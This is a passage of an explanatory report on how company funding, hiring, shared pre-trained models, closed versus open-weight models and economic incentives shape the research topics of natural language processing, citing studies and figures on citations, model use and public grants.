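| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | Thanks to a company for money | ACL and EMNLP, 2018–2022 | 11% |

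### Grants and joint projects

A company can invite grant proposals on a topic it chooses, which gives professors who need to pay their doctoral students a financial reason to study that topic.

Companies favour particular topics. Abdalla and colleagues compared the 30 companies with the most NLP papers across the 15 most common topics. Microsoft published on all 15, but Salesforce, which sells software for dealing with customers, concentrated on dialogue systems, and Alphabet, which runs Google Translate, concentrated on machine translation. SAP, which sells business software, published mainly on meaning, such as how a program can tell a river bank from a savings bank. These papers have company authors, so they don't show whether professors move towards a company's topics after taking a grant from it. Abdalla and colleagues did not follow professors over time to find out.

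*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* compares papers by source of funding. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or charitable funding and 72% for papers with none. The paper interprets this as lower thematic diversity in company-funded work. However, the gap of two percentage points between company-funded papers and those with public or charitable funding is weak evidence, and the fields are so broad that the measure might miss a shift from grammar to chatbots. Company-funded papers also cited linguistics more than other papers did, which is not what critics of corporate influence would predict, but this may reflect the large number of NLP papers among them.

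Research on joint projects offers some evidence that companies don't use them to steer academics. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found 1,919 with authors from both universities and companies. Academics led most of these joint papers, and the content did not differ significantly from that of other papers. If companies used partnerships to pull academics onto unusual topics, the joint papers would probably differ from the rest. However, the two groups would also look alike if all researchers already studied what companies wanted, whether or not companies paid them. The result therefore weakens the case for steering through partnerships more than the case that companies have shifted the whole field.

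Many of the closest partnerships that Abdalla and colleagues found are local, such as those between Microsoft and the University of Washington, near its headquarters, and between Salesforce and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. A better test could therefore be whether professors near a new company laboratory move towards its topics faster than similar professors elsewhere. Companies choose locations partly for the local expertise, so the comparison would have to account for what those professors were already working on.

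### Internships and first jobs

An intern usually joins a company team for a few months and works on a problem that suits the team, often with data and hardware that the university lacks. The work may become a paper, then a thesis chapter. Company money could plausibly influence research questions in this way, before students have settled on a speciality. Students made up 37% of the ACL authors in the sample. But Abdalla and colleagues recorded the names of the companies, not the students' projects, so the 74% figure cannot show whether anyone changed topic. A more informative study would compare students' papers from before and after an internship with those of classmates who stayed on campus.

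In Europe, 65% of students had company ties, compared with 38% of professors. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that younger Europeans may be more willing to take company money, or more dependent on it. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the student figure includes internships while the professor figure covers grants and awards. But the same difference in measurement applies to the United States and China, where the gap between students and professors is much smaller.

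A student can also choose a topic with future employers in mind, without having received any company money. According to Brookings, companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In the life sciences, the share was between 30% and 40% over the same period. The Computing Research Association's survey of American departments, which is broader and more recent, suggests that the shift has levelled off. Industry took 60.4% of new computing PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. The number of computer science doctorates grew by about half over those five years, so companies, universities and other employers all hired many more people.

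Ahmed told Eastwood, for *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, that if industry's benchmarks win, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow its lead "instead of thinking about things differently." That worry is a prediction, but Ahmed has also described something closer to an observation. Many researchers interviewed by Ahmed had abandoned lines of research because they could not compete with industry, according to *Risk of 'industrial capture' looms over AI revolution*, a Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets. This is direct testimony that people changed topic, although they seem to have been avoiding companies' topics rather than chasing their money.

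### Moving to a company, or working for two employers

Established academics also leave for industry. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that linked publications to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over the same period, in 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

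After moving permanently from a university to a company, researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average, and their patents rose more than sixfold from a low base. Some of their knowledge probably stayed inside the company and out of the open literature. This does not establish that they changed subject, since someone could work on speech recognition in both places and stop writing about it.

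Selection makes it hard to judge how industry hiring affects the direction of research. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, compared researchers who moved to industry with similar ones who stayed, and found that those working on deep learning were more likely to go. Companies were evidently hiring people who already did the work they wanted. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security) cites a 2025 estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. If the people who leave are mostly deep learning specialists, their departure alone should make university research less like industry's. Hiring would pull university research towards industry's only if the people who remain,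 or their students, imitated those who left.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* provides some evidence that scholars' research tends to become less novel and less influential after they join a company. However, companies recruit people at the height of their success, so some decline would be likely wherever they worked. Novelty is also distinct from topic, since a researcher can do routine work on a new subject.

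Some academics take a company job while keeping their university job. A professor with both can offer students data and computing power, but may also bring the company's research problems into the university. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that AI academics earned a growing share of their income from secondary employment after 2017. Payroll records can identify a second employer, but they can't show whether the professor's students now work on that employer's questions.

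### What companies let their researchers study and publish

Employers have much more direct power over their own staff. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes how Google's AI laboratory has organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, its main model. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products. DeepMind also reassigned most of the people behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning program for predicting protein structures, to other topics. Some moved to genomics, enzyme design or nuclear fusion rather than language models.

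DeepMind has become more cautious about publishing as well. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the laboratory had toughened its internal reviews and begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products or give away valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publication. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their largest models or the amount of data used to train them.

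Staff can resist by leaving. DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures the data company Zeki compiled from public information. Rival offers and low morale contributed to the departures, so not everyone left over research freedom. Of those who left in the past year, 60% joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Moving between such companies may not much change the range of questions researchers study.

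The best-known dispute over an NLP topic took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models, and managers wanted the authors to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru left Google, which called the departure a resignation, though Gebru called it a dismissal. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite the case as an example of an employer's interests conflicting with research. However, companies do not suppress every embarrassing result. In 2018, while Gebru was working at Microsoft, she and the academic Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face recognition systems, including Microsoft's own, had racial and gender biases.

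Company researchers may avoid such subjects even without a dispute. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate research on AI safety focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as testing, than on problems like bias once people are using it. Like the pattern in social media research, this difference between groups of researchers doesn't show that academics changed course.

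### Conference sponsorship

Companies also help pay for the conferences. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis ranked the main sponsors of ACL conferences over ten years. The association's treasurer did not answer their request for payment figures, so they gave each sponsor one point for a place in the year's top tier, half a point for the next tier, a quarter for the one below, and so on. Their ranking therefore reflects visibility, and the actual payments could be distributed quite differently.

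Of these ties, conference sponsorship also has the weakest connection to research questions, because sponsors do not choose the papers and reviewers do not know the authors' names. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis object that conferences have become a place for companies to promote their products and recruit, which could draw students towards the work being promoted. They offer no evidence that the mix of papers changes when a sponsor arrives or leaves. This would be fairly easy to check, since conference websites usually list sponsors.

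### DARPA's money and its conditions

NLP relied on a few funders before Google existed. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that before DARPA began to insist on yearly measurements, it did not ask for deliverables or even a statement of work. At that time, the field centred on a few American institutions.

The interviewees disagree about who was responsible for the change. One blamed Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. Others pointed to two programme managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a published tribute to Wayne dates the change in DARPA's priorities to the mid-1980s. The date matters because benchmarks took hold in the 1990s. A change in the 1980s could have started the field's devotion to scores, whereas a change in 2001 would have reinforced a habit that researchers already had, perhaps from adopting machine learning methods.

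Some interviewees believed that the funder's metrics held back ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which now dominate the field but remained out of favour until about 2011. Others thought that the field had needed the discipline.

DARPA's history also complicates the argument that concentrated funding makes research timid. Before yearly metrics were introduced, the field depended heavily on this one agency, yet people remember those years as adventurous. The conditions attached to the money seem to have mattered more than the number of funders. But these memories come from people who did well in the field, and applicants whom DARPA turned down might remember those years differently.

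### Public funding now

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that 51% of papers at ten AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged public or charitable money, while about 10% acknowledged company money. The company share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Critics often compare public budgets with company spending. According to Brookings, American agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. This comparison explains why universities struggle to keep their staff, but it is less useful for working out who pays for university research, because DeepMind spent most of its budget on its own work.

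Governments remain the main outside funders of academic AI research, but American professors now have a harder time getting federal grants. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The share of proposals that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. However, NSF could have produced the same figures by paying more of each multi-year grant in the first year, so they do not prove a lasting shift.

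Public money can narrow research too. Allen and Taufer argue that universities may hire staff and design courses around a few national priorities, such as AI and quantum computing. They also argue that professors who need grants for promotion may study what is fundable rather than what they think is most important. Large programmes with short deadlines favour institutions that already have a team in place. For instance, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science in March 2026 and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. An NSF programme that supported early-career researchers outside the leading universities is inactive. Allen and Taufer do not claim to have measured the effect on research topics, which they present as a concern to be tested through surveys and interviews.

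Scarcer public grants could also strengthen the other ties, because a professor who has just lost four NSF competitions is less able to turn down a company's offer.

### The case for company money

Abdalla and colleagues point to studies of other fields in which professors with industry funding published more and produced more patents. Papers with industry funding are also cited more often. The funding may not fully explain either difference, since productive professors also find it easier to attract companies. Abdalla and colleagues note that researchers who study science policy mostly approve of industry funding, while philosophers of science mostly consider it corrosive. Both groups could be right, because the policy researchers tend to look at output and the philosophers at independence.

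Companies also bring legitimate research problems that academics might overlook. For example, a translation system that works on a tidy test set may fail when millions of people type slang into it. Commercial interest can also produce basic science. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation. Alphabet's concentration on translation therefore gave the rest of the field its most important method, even though that concentration looks like a narrow commercial preference in a table of topics.

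Thompson, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told Eastwood that industry's research strength "isn't something to vilify", since it leads to cheaper and better products. The concern is work that nobody can sell, such as checking companies' models for bias. Thompson contrasts AI with drug development, where universities can identify promising targets at reasonable cost and companies then pay for the clinical trials. In AI, the same large model often serves both basic research and the product, so it is harder to leave the basic research to universities. Brookings therefore recommends helping universities keep their researchers, for example by paying competitive salaries through a scheme like the Canada Research Chairs.

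### Proposals for disclosure

Much of the uncertainty about these ties comes from the lack of proper records. Abdalla and colleagues had to search hundreds of researchers' personal web pages for information that those researchers could have supplied in a few minutes. They propose a central database of financial relationships between authors and companies, modelled on ORCID, the registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifying number.

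Medical journals have long expected authors to declare such interests, and the Brookings article shows why readers might want the same in AI. Its disclosure lists Microsoft, IBM and Accenture among the funders of the MIT project behind it. The article still criticizes industry's dominance, but it also recommends cloud computing for academics, which Microsoft and IBM sell. The recommendation may be sound, but readers can judge it better if they know who funded the project.

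To show whether money changes research topics, the database would need the date, size and purpose of each payment, not just the company's name. It would also need gifts to departments, since these can affect people who never took company money. Even a complete database would miss students who pick a fashionable thesis topic in the hope of a job at Google, because there is no payment to record.

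## How shared models, datasets and software set the terms for everyone else

A database of payments would also miss researchers who have never taken a company's money but run all their experiments on its model. Google released BERT for free in 2018, and no one had to use it. But a free tool makes some projects much cheaper than others, and so affects which ones researchers choose.

Suppose a doctoral student has two ideas for a program that detects sarcasm. One uses a standard neural network. The other represents sentences in a new way, which the student would have to program and train from scratch. If both would take six months, the student can pick the more interesting one. Then a company releases a pre-trained model that cuts the standard project to two weeks. The unusual project still takes six months, which is now long enough for a classmate to finish a dozen standard ones.

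Reviewers will probably also ask how the unusual program compares with the released model, which has the advantage of training on billions of words. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that researchers now have to match the accuracy of Google's system. In the past, the researcher recalled, everyone knew that system was better because it ran on the entire internet, but nobody had to match it.

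A student who uses a released model also has to accept its design. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so someone studying the plots of novels must cut each one into hundreds of pieces or find another model. Properly removing the limit requires training a new model, which is the expense the student was using BERT to avoid.

### Hardware and software lotteries

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. They mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly, and they succeeded once researchers could run them on GPUs, which were originally built for computer games and do this quickly. Researchers who tried large networks on the older machines could reasonably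 conclude that the method did not work. Some senior researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues blamed funders' metrics for the same delay. Both explanations could be right, since a method that is too slow to train properly will also score badly.

Manufacturers now design chips with neural networks in mind, so unusual methods may be at a greater disadvantage than before. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip design specialists, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at the operations that commercial neural networks need, and calls any idea that departs from them a "high-risk long shot" at best. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text generation. Most transformers write one token after another, while a text diffusion model starts with a garbled passage and improves all of it over several rounds. If engineers keep tuning hardware for the usual kind of transformer,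 researchers might neglect diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

Such claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how a neglected method would have performed on chips built for it, so its supporters can always blame the chips. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. But manufacturers have more reason to listen to a company that orders thousands of chips than to a university group with four GPUs, and Google designs its own chips.

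Software can favour some ideas over others in the same way, and several of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees had seen this happen. The researchers conducted 26 interviews between November 2022 and May 2023. They picked people who differed in employer, seniority, location and research area, then asked them to recommend others. About 69% were academics and the rest worked in industry. All had published at least three papers in NLP or neighbouring fields, most worked in the West, and the academics were all at research-intensive universities. The sample therefore left out people who had given up on NLP, including any who may have left because the standard tools did not suit their questions. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning.

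The interviewees remembered writing their own code for each project or using software from their own group. One had spent about 90% of the time reprogramming other people's methods. Some subfields did share software, such as machine translation, where many researchers used a toolkit called Moses. Later tools spread through the whole field. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch are general frameworks that handle the arithmetic of neural networks, and Hugging Face's library lets a user load a pre-trained model with a few lines of code. One interviewee said that people are going to do the things that software makes easy.

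The interviewees saw benefits in shared tools. New students used to need about six months to get started and now need a few weeks. Teachers can show people with no background in computer science how to build a language program. Results are also easier to check when researchers use the same software. Some interviewees regarded a successful tool as implicit funding, because it lets a group take on projects it could not otherwise afford. Like a grant, though, a tool supports only certain kinds of project, and several interviewees feared that this pushed people towards more incremental work.

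Shared software can also spread mistakes. One researcher used popular evaluation code that needed data in a particular format but didn't check for it. When the data was in a different format, the code produced hugely inflated scores on a widely cited dataset. Others found many bugs in PyTorch and Hugging Face's library, but said these were hard to diagnose because people trust the tools. Some older researchers stopped asking students to program methods from scratch, either because the methods had become too complicated or because there was no time.

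After BERT, researchers who already used the same software began to use the same models. Gururaja and colleagues report that 46.7% of the Anthology's papers in 2021 cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than a fifth of the Anthology's papers in one year. The paper that introduced the transformer reached 27% in 2021, and the one that introduced GloVe, a set of numerical representations of words, reached 21% in 2019. GloVe came from Stanford, so a university could still supply one of the field's most popular tools shortly before companies took over that role.

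### How much conference papers depend on industry

To measure use rather than citation, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues read 100 papers drawn at random from the 829 in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2022 for *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023). They recorded the pre-trained models and datasets each paper used and the earlier best scores it tried to beat. When a paper worked under a restriction, such as having very little training data, they also recorded any unrestricted result that served as an upper limit. If a model had started from the parameters of an older one, they counted the older one too.

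Of 100 papers from a leading conference, 87 used a pre-trained model. The proportion was 86% both for papers written only by academics and for those with an industry author. Few researchers seem to have found it practical to do without such a model, though in principle they could.

Aitken and colleagues classed a cited work as industry's if at least one author worked for a for-profit company. Industry accounted for more than half of the cited works from 2022 in every category. Only 13.3% of the papers published in the ACL Anthology that year had an industry author. Aitken and colleagues used this as the expected share and concluded that researchers cite industry's work at least three times as often as expected.

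This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. If exactly half of the cited works came from industry, a baseline of 13.3% would give a ratio of 50 / 13.3, or about 3.8. But 44% of the 100 sampled papers had an industry author, and with that as the baseline, the ratio falls to 50 / 44, or about 1.1. Even if every cited work came from industry, the ratio would then be only 100 / 44, or about 2.3, so a threefold excess would be impossible.

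The 13.3% figure is probably too low, because it includes workshop papers, which are unlikely to become standard tools or record holders, and because Abdalla and colleagues, who supplied it, did not count every for-profit employer. The 44% figure is too high for much of the older work. It is also uncertain, because it comes from a random sample of 100 papers and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Large technology companies had authors on about a quarter of EMNLP papers from 2019 to 2021, so if their papers received half of the citations to work from those years, that would be about twice the expected rate. Industry's work is probably over-represented among the citations, but by a factor closer to two than to four.

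The evidence is much stronger for pre-trained models than for the other categories. Academics and everyone else relied overwhelmingly on industry's models, and no plausible baseline would account for this. Models are also the hardest of these resources for a university to replace.

Whoever assembles a dataset chooses the language, the kind of text and what counts as a correct answer, and everyone who reports a score on it accepts those choices. When Aitken and colleagues counted a paper as industry work if it had at least one company author, 16 of the sampled papers that introduced a new dataset came from industry and 10 from academia. When they classed papers by the majority of their authors instead, the numbers swapped. Much of industry's apparent lead came from joint papers in which academics outnumbered company staff. GLUE, a well-known set of language tests, had five university authors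 and one at DeepMind, so the majority rule would make it academic work. These counts don't measure whether most papers use the same few datasets, which could shape the field no matter who made them.

Industry seems to have an advantage in setting records, though this depends on how improvement is calculated. Academic and industry papers claimed about the same number of best scores. Industry's average improvement was more than twice as large in percentage terms, but nearly identical in points. This is because industry papers more often started from a low score, and a ten-point gain doubles a score of 10 but raises a score of 80 by only an eighth. Aitken and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer new tasks, or be better able to tackle them, while academics stay with established tests. If so, this contradicts the view that companies are more timid than academics.

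Aitken and colleagues do not claim to have proved that companies have steered research questions or findings towards their own interests. They suggest testing for such corporate capture by comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement.

### The models that NLP papers use now

The models have changed almost completely since that survey. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list every model run in each of 74,029 Anthology papers from 2018 to June 2026. In a manual check of 100 papers, about 95% of the extracted models were correct. The study sorted the models into three main kinds: pre-trained models of BERT's generation, closed models available only through a company's service, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives the share of papers at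 three main conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) that used at least one model of each kind. The closed models are those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Year | BERT's generation | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 82% | 33% | 23% |
| 2024 | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| 2025 | 44% | 65% | 82% |
| 2026, to June | 31% | 65% | 88% |

Researchers quickly abandoned BERT once more capable models appeared, so any one model's hold on the field can be brief. But most of them moved to other companies' models, and they had little more say in the design of those models than in BERT's.

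Nearly half of all Anthology papers since 2023 used a closed model from one of three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of these papers, about four times as many as Google's and six times as many as Anthropic's. Dong and colleagues warn that much of what the field believes about language models in general may therefore be about one company's products. Companies charge by the token, and some languages need many more tokens than others to express the same thing. A study of what it costs to process Burmese with OpenAI's models, for instance, may reveal more about how OpenAI splits words than about language models in general.

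These counts do not distinguish between a paper about GPT-4 and one that includes it as one of several models tested. Papers that used open-weight models tried 4.6 of them on average, and many authors presumably add a well-known closed model for comparison. Others use one to label data or grade answers. The figures establish that papers very often use OpenAI's models, but not that so many research questions depend on them.

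Meta's Llama family was the most common open-weight model family in papers over the whole period. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers, compared with 8,788 for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 5,359 for models from the French company Mistral. The median size was 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, which is consistent with the limits on university equipment.

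### The rise of Chinese open-weight models

The leading supplier of open-weight language models has changed recently, which totals since 2018 do not show. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models on Hugging Face. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, 942 million of them for Qwen, and American models had 723 million. Qwen was also the base for 69% of new adaptations uploaded in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

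*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the text of scientific papers in all fields and found 157,446 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. This is a better measure of research use than download counts, because automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may run it for millions of customers. Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while Qwen rose to 22.0%. Among papers that used several families, Qwen was almost as common as GPT, appearing in 62.1% of them compared with GPT's 64.6%. Llama's share fell in both groups between 2025 and 2026.

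Scientists' move to open-weight models probably has more to do with price, language coverage, performance and local support than with a growing regard for openness, though Dunivin's study cannot separate those four reasons. Dunivin compared papers by their authors' locations, adjusting for field and date. In 2026, papers with a lead or senior author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. But they were slightly less likely than the other papers to use an open-weight model from elsewhere. A preference for openness should have made them more likely to use those models too.

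This only partly supports the argument about concentrated power. Dunivin describes scientists' dependence as "distributed rather than dissolved." American companies no longer supply nearly everyone, and a researcher unhappy with one model's design has several serious alternatives, but Alibaba is also a very large company with its own commercial aims.

### What researchers cannot learn from closed models

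Closed models limit the questions that outsiders can answer, no matter how many outsiders try. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which scientific claims each kind of model can support. A closed model can show that something is possible, because one success proves it. It can also propose solutions that a person or program then checks. Most other uses of closed models have at least one of three problems.

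A company may change a model without changing its name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of identifying prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. A researcher who repeats an experiment and gets a different result may not know whether the original result was wrong or the model has changed.

A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden components, such as secret instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model learned to add or passed the sum to another program. Comparing two such products can establish which is better, but not why.

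A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, but a fully closed one returns only the finished text. Linguists typically study a model's grasp of grammar by comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and a slightly incorrect one, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". Asking a chatbot which sentence is better is a different experiment, because the model has no access to its own probabilities.

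The missing information is the clearest case of a tool's design determining what people can study. Someone studying how models represent grammar has to use an open-weight model, which may be less capable, or change the question. Even open weights are sometimes not enough, according to Michaelov and colleagues. A researcher who wants to know whether a model learned a rule or memorised examples may need the training data, which most companies keep secret.

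Companies also retire old models. By June 2026, 71.6% of the Anthology papers that used closed models from the three companies had used at least one that had since been marked for retirement, and 34.3% had used at least one that had already been shut down. These percentages overstate the damage, because a paper that compared five models may still hold up without one of them. Dong and colleagues counted 1,348 papers, about 7% of the total, in which every closed model had been shut down, so nobody can rerun that part of the work through an official service. But some losses must have gone uncounted, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

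A paper's findings may still be true after the model it used is retired. If the researchers published the model's raw answers, others can still check the analysis, and if the claim was about language models in general, they can test it on a newer one. Dong and colleagues therefore propose that researchers release those answers, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or admit that exact replication will be impossible. But many papers do none of these. Dong and colleagues cite a review of 85 software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, partly because model versions had been retired or were not specified.

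Governments can also cut off access. In 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Outside researchers cannot check what a company reports about these models or build on them, and by the time they get access to something similar, the company's staff may have moved on to other questions.

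Closed models have one advantage for poorer researchers because using them requires no GPUs. In an illustrative budget, Dong and colleagues put the cost of classifying 45,000 short texts with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $11. They also compared countries' wealth with the models their researchers used. Countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher tended to have a GDP per person 20% to 33% higher, depending on the year. For closed models, the link was statistically clear only in 2024. These are correlations between countries, but they fit the idea that a paid service can be easier to access than a free model that needs expensive hardware. A researcher in a poor country may therefore be able to afford only a closed model, even if an open-weight one would offer more control over the experiment.

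### Publicly minded alternatives

The industry researcher who compared large language models to the Large Hadron Collider granted that closed models were "non-scientific" in many ways, but thought computer science was having its "CERN moment", after the European laboratory that runs the collider. On this view, a field can work well with a few enormous instruments that most researchers could never build. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider and the Hubble Space Telescope are public projects, unlike most large language models. Physicists from many countries help decide what CERN builds and can find out how it works, while users of GPT-4 have no comparable role. Most of the other interviewees doubted that experiments on closed models were scientifically valid.

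Some groups have tried to build models that are closer to a public resource. More than a thousand volunteer researchers developed BLOOM, released in 2022, and trained it on a French public supercomputer to handle 46 human languages. A company, Hugging Face, coordinated the project. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, released in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and parameters of its Olmo models. Researchers can therefore investigate where an Olmo model's ability came from and retrain part of the system to test the answer, which they cannot do with Llama or Qwen.

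Few researchers seem to use these models as their main tool. Dunivin counts seven well-known open-weight families separately and groups the many others together, including BLOOM, Apertus and Olmo. In 2026, that whole group accounted for 7.0% of the papers that used a single family. It appeared in 31.2% of the papers that used several families, so researchers are more willing to include lesser-known models in a comparison than to rely on one.

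Olmo's downloads are also modest. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million for the Allen Institute between August 2025 and late March 2026, compared with 8.6 million for IBM's open models. Qwen gained about 617 million over roughly the same months, some forty times the Allen Institute's count. Its total since November 2023 rose from 325 million in September 2025 to 942 million.

The best sign of demand for full openness may be the popularity of Pythia, the family of small models that Khandelwal and colleagues used in their timing experiments. The nonprofit EleutherAI released it in 2023 with its training data and copies of each model saved at many points during training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. By May 2026, the version with 160 million parameters had reached 13.4 million downloads, which put it among the ten most downloaded language models with fewer than a billion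 parameters. Automated tests probably account for some of these downloads, but Pythia is years old and too weak to be useful as a chatbot, so much of the rest likely comes from research.

The open projects are less popular than Qwen even though Olmo and Apertus both come in versions with about 8 billion parameters, the typical size of an open-weight model in an NLP paper. A researcher with four GPUs could switch to either without buying anything. However, results from a less familiar model are harder to compare with earlier papers, and reviewers may ask why the researcher did not use a stronger one. Dunivin concludes that scientists adopt open models when these are also competitive on performance and cost. A public project that hopes to reduce companies' influence on the field therefore has to keep releasing models that are nearly as good as theirs, which takes a steady budget.

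## Why well-resourced groups might prefer safe research

A public project that has to keep up with companies' models has little money for approaches that may fail. The companies have far more, yet critics expect them and the richest universities to do the most conservative research, meaning research that extends the dominant method in small steps with largely predictable results. Fine-tuning BERT on one more collection of film reviews is an example, because researchers expect a good score.

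Applied, expensive or profitable research can still be risky. The transformer, for example, came out of Google's work on machine translation. A huge training run can be a gamble if nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. A cheap study of grammar with no commercial use can be conservative if it repeats a familiar method in another language. The risk of a project is also easy to underestimate in hindsight, since a successful gamble soon looks obvious.

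Critics suggest that companies want results they can put into products soon, that prominent academics have reputations to protect, and that reviewers reward higher scores on familiar benchmarks. Economists have studied the commercial incentive in the most detail.

### A safe project and a risky one

A made-up example shows how sensible people can all avoid a promising idea. A researcher can spend a year improving the dominant method, for a guaranteed benefit of 10, or developing an alternative that works with probability 0.3. If the alternative works, it is worth 50 to society, but its inventor gets only a fifth of that benefit because other people copy the idea and build on it.

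Expected value to society: 0.3 × 50 = 15

Expected value to the inventor: 0.3 × 50 × 1/5 = 3

Society would gain more from the alternative than from the dominant method (15 against 10), but the researcher gains more from the dominant method (10 against 3). The same is true for every other researcher, so nobody develops the alternative. Even researchers who don't mind risk avoid it, and those who dislike risk have an extra reason to.

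This result depends on researchers keeping a smaller share of the value from the alternative than from the dominant method. In the example, they keep a fifth of the alternative's value and all of the dominant method's. If they kept only a fifth of both, the dominant method would be worth 2 to them, and they would all prefer the alternative. If the dominant method were still worth 10 to them, the inventor would have to keep more than two thirds of the alternative's value to prefer it. Some difference in shares is plausible, because an improvement to a familiar method fits existing products and benchmarks, while rivals may profit most from a new method. For example, Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

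The example also assumes that the safe project gives the full 10 to each researcher who chooses it. If they had to share the 10, three researchers would get 3.3 each and stay. With a fourth, each would get 2.5, and one of them would do better to switch to the alternative.

Wealth does not affect the choice in this example, so a student with a laptop and a company with a hundred thousand GPUs make the same one. The example can explain why a whole field prefers safe research, but not why its richest members would prefer it more than the rest.

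### How competition can lead researchers away from good ideas

The example assumes that the inventor's share is small. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) derives a similar problem from timing. In the simplest version of its model, a scientist divides time between a technology people use now and another that may replace it. Improving the current technology brings an immediate reward, while improving the other brings none until people start using it. By then, somebody else may have produced a better version and taken the reward.

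Suppose the new technology has an even chance of taking over, and there is a 0.8 probability that somebody else will have overtaken the scientist's improvement by then. A successful improvement to the current technology brings 1 now and, on average, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 later. A successful improvement to the new technology brings nothing now and the same 0.1 later. The scientist therefore values success with the current technology 11 times as highly as success with the new one.

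Society also benefits when other people build on the scientist's work. If each further improvement raises quality by half, success is worth 1.7 to society with the current technology and 0.7 with the new one, a ratio of about 2.4. Society would also favour the current technology, but much less strongly than the scientist would. Acemoglu's real-world example is the car industry, which until the 2000s worked almost entirely on petrol vehicles even though many people expected a large future market for alternatives.

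Acemoglu suggests diversity among researchers as a partial remedy. Some researchers will be better suited to the neglected technology, expect it to take over sooner, or enjoy working on it. In NLP, such people presumably kept working on neural networks through the decades when the method was out of favour.

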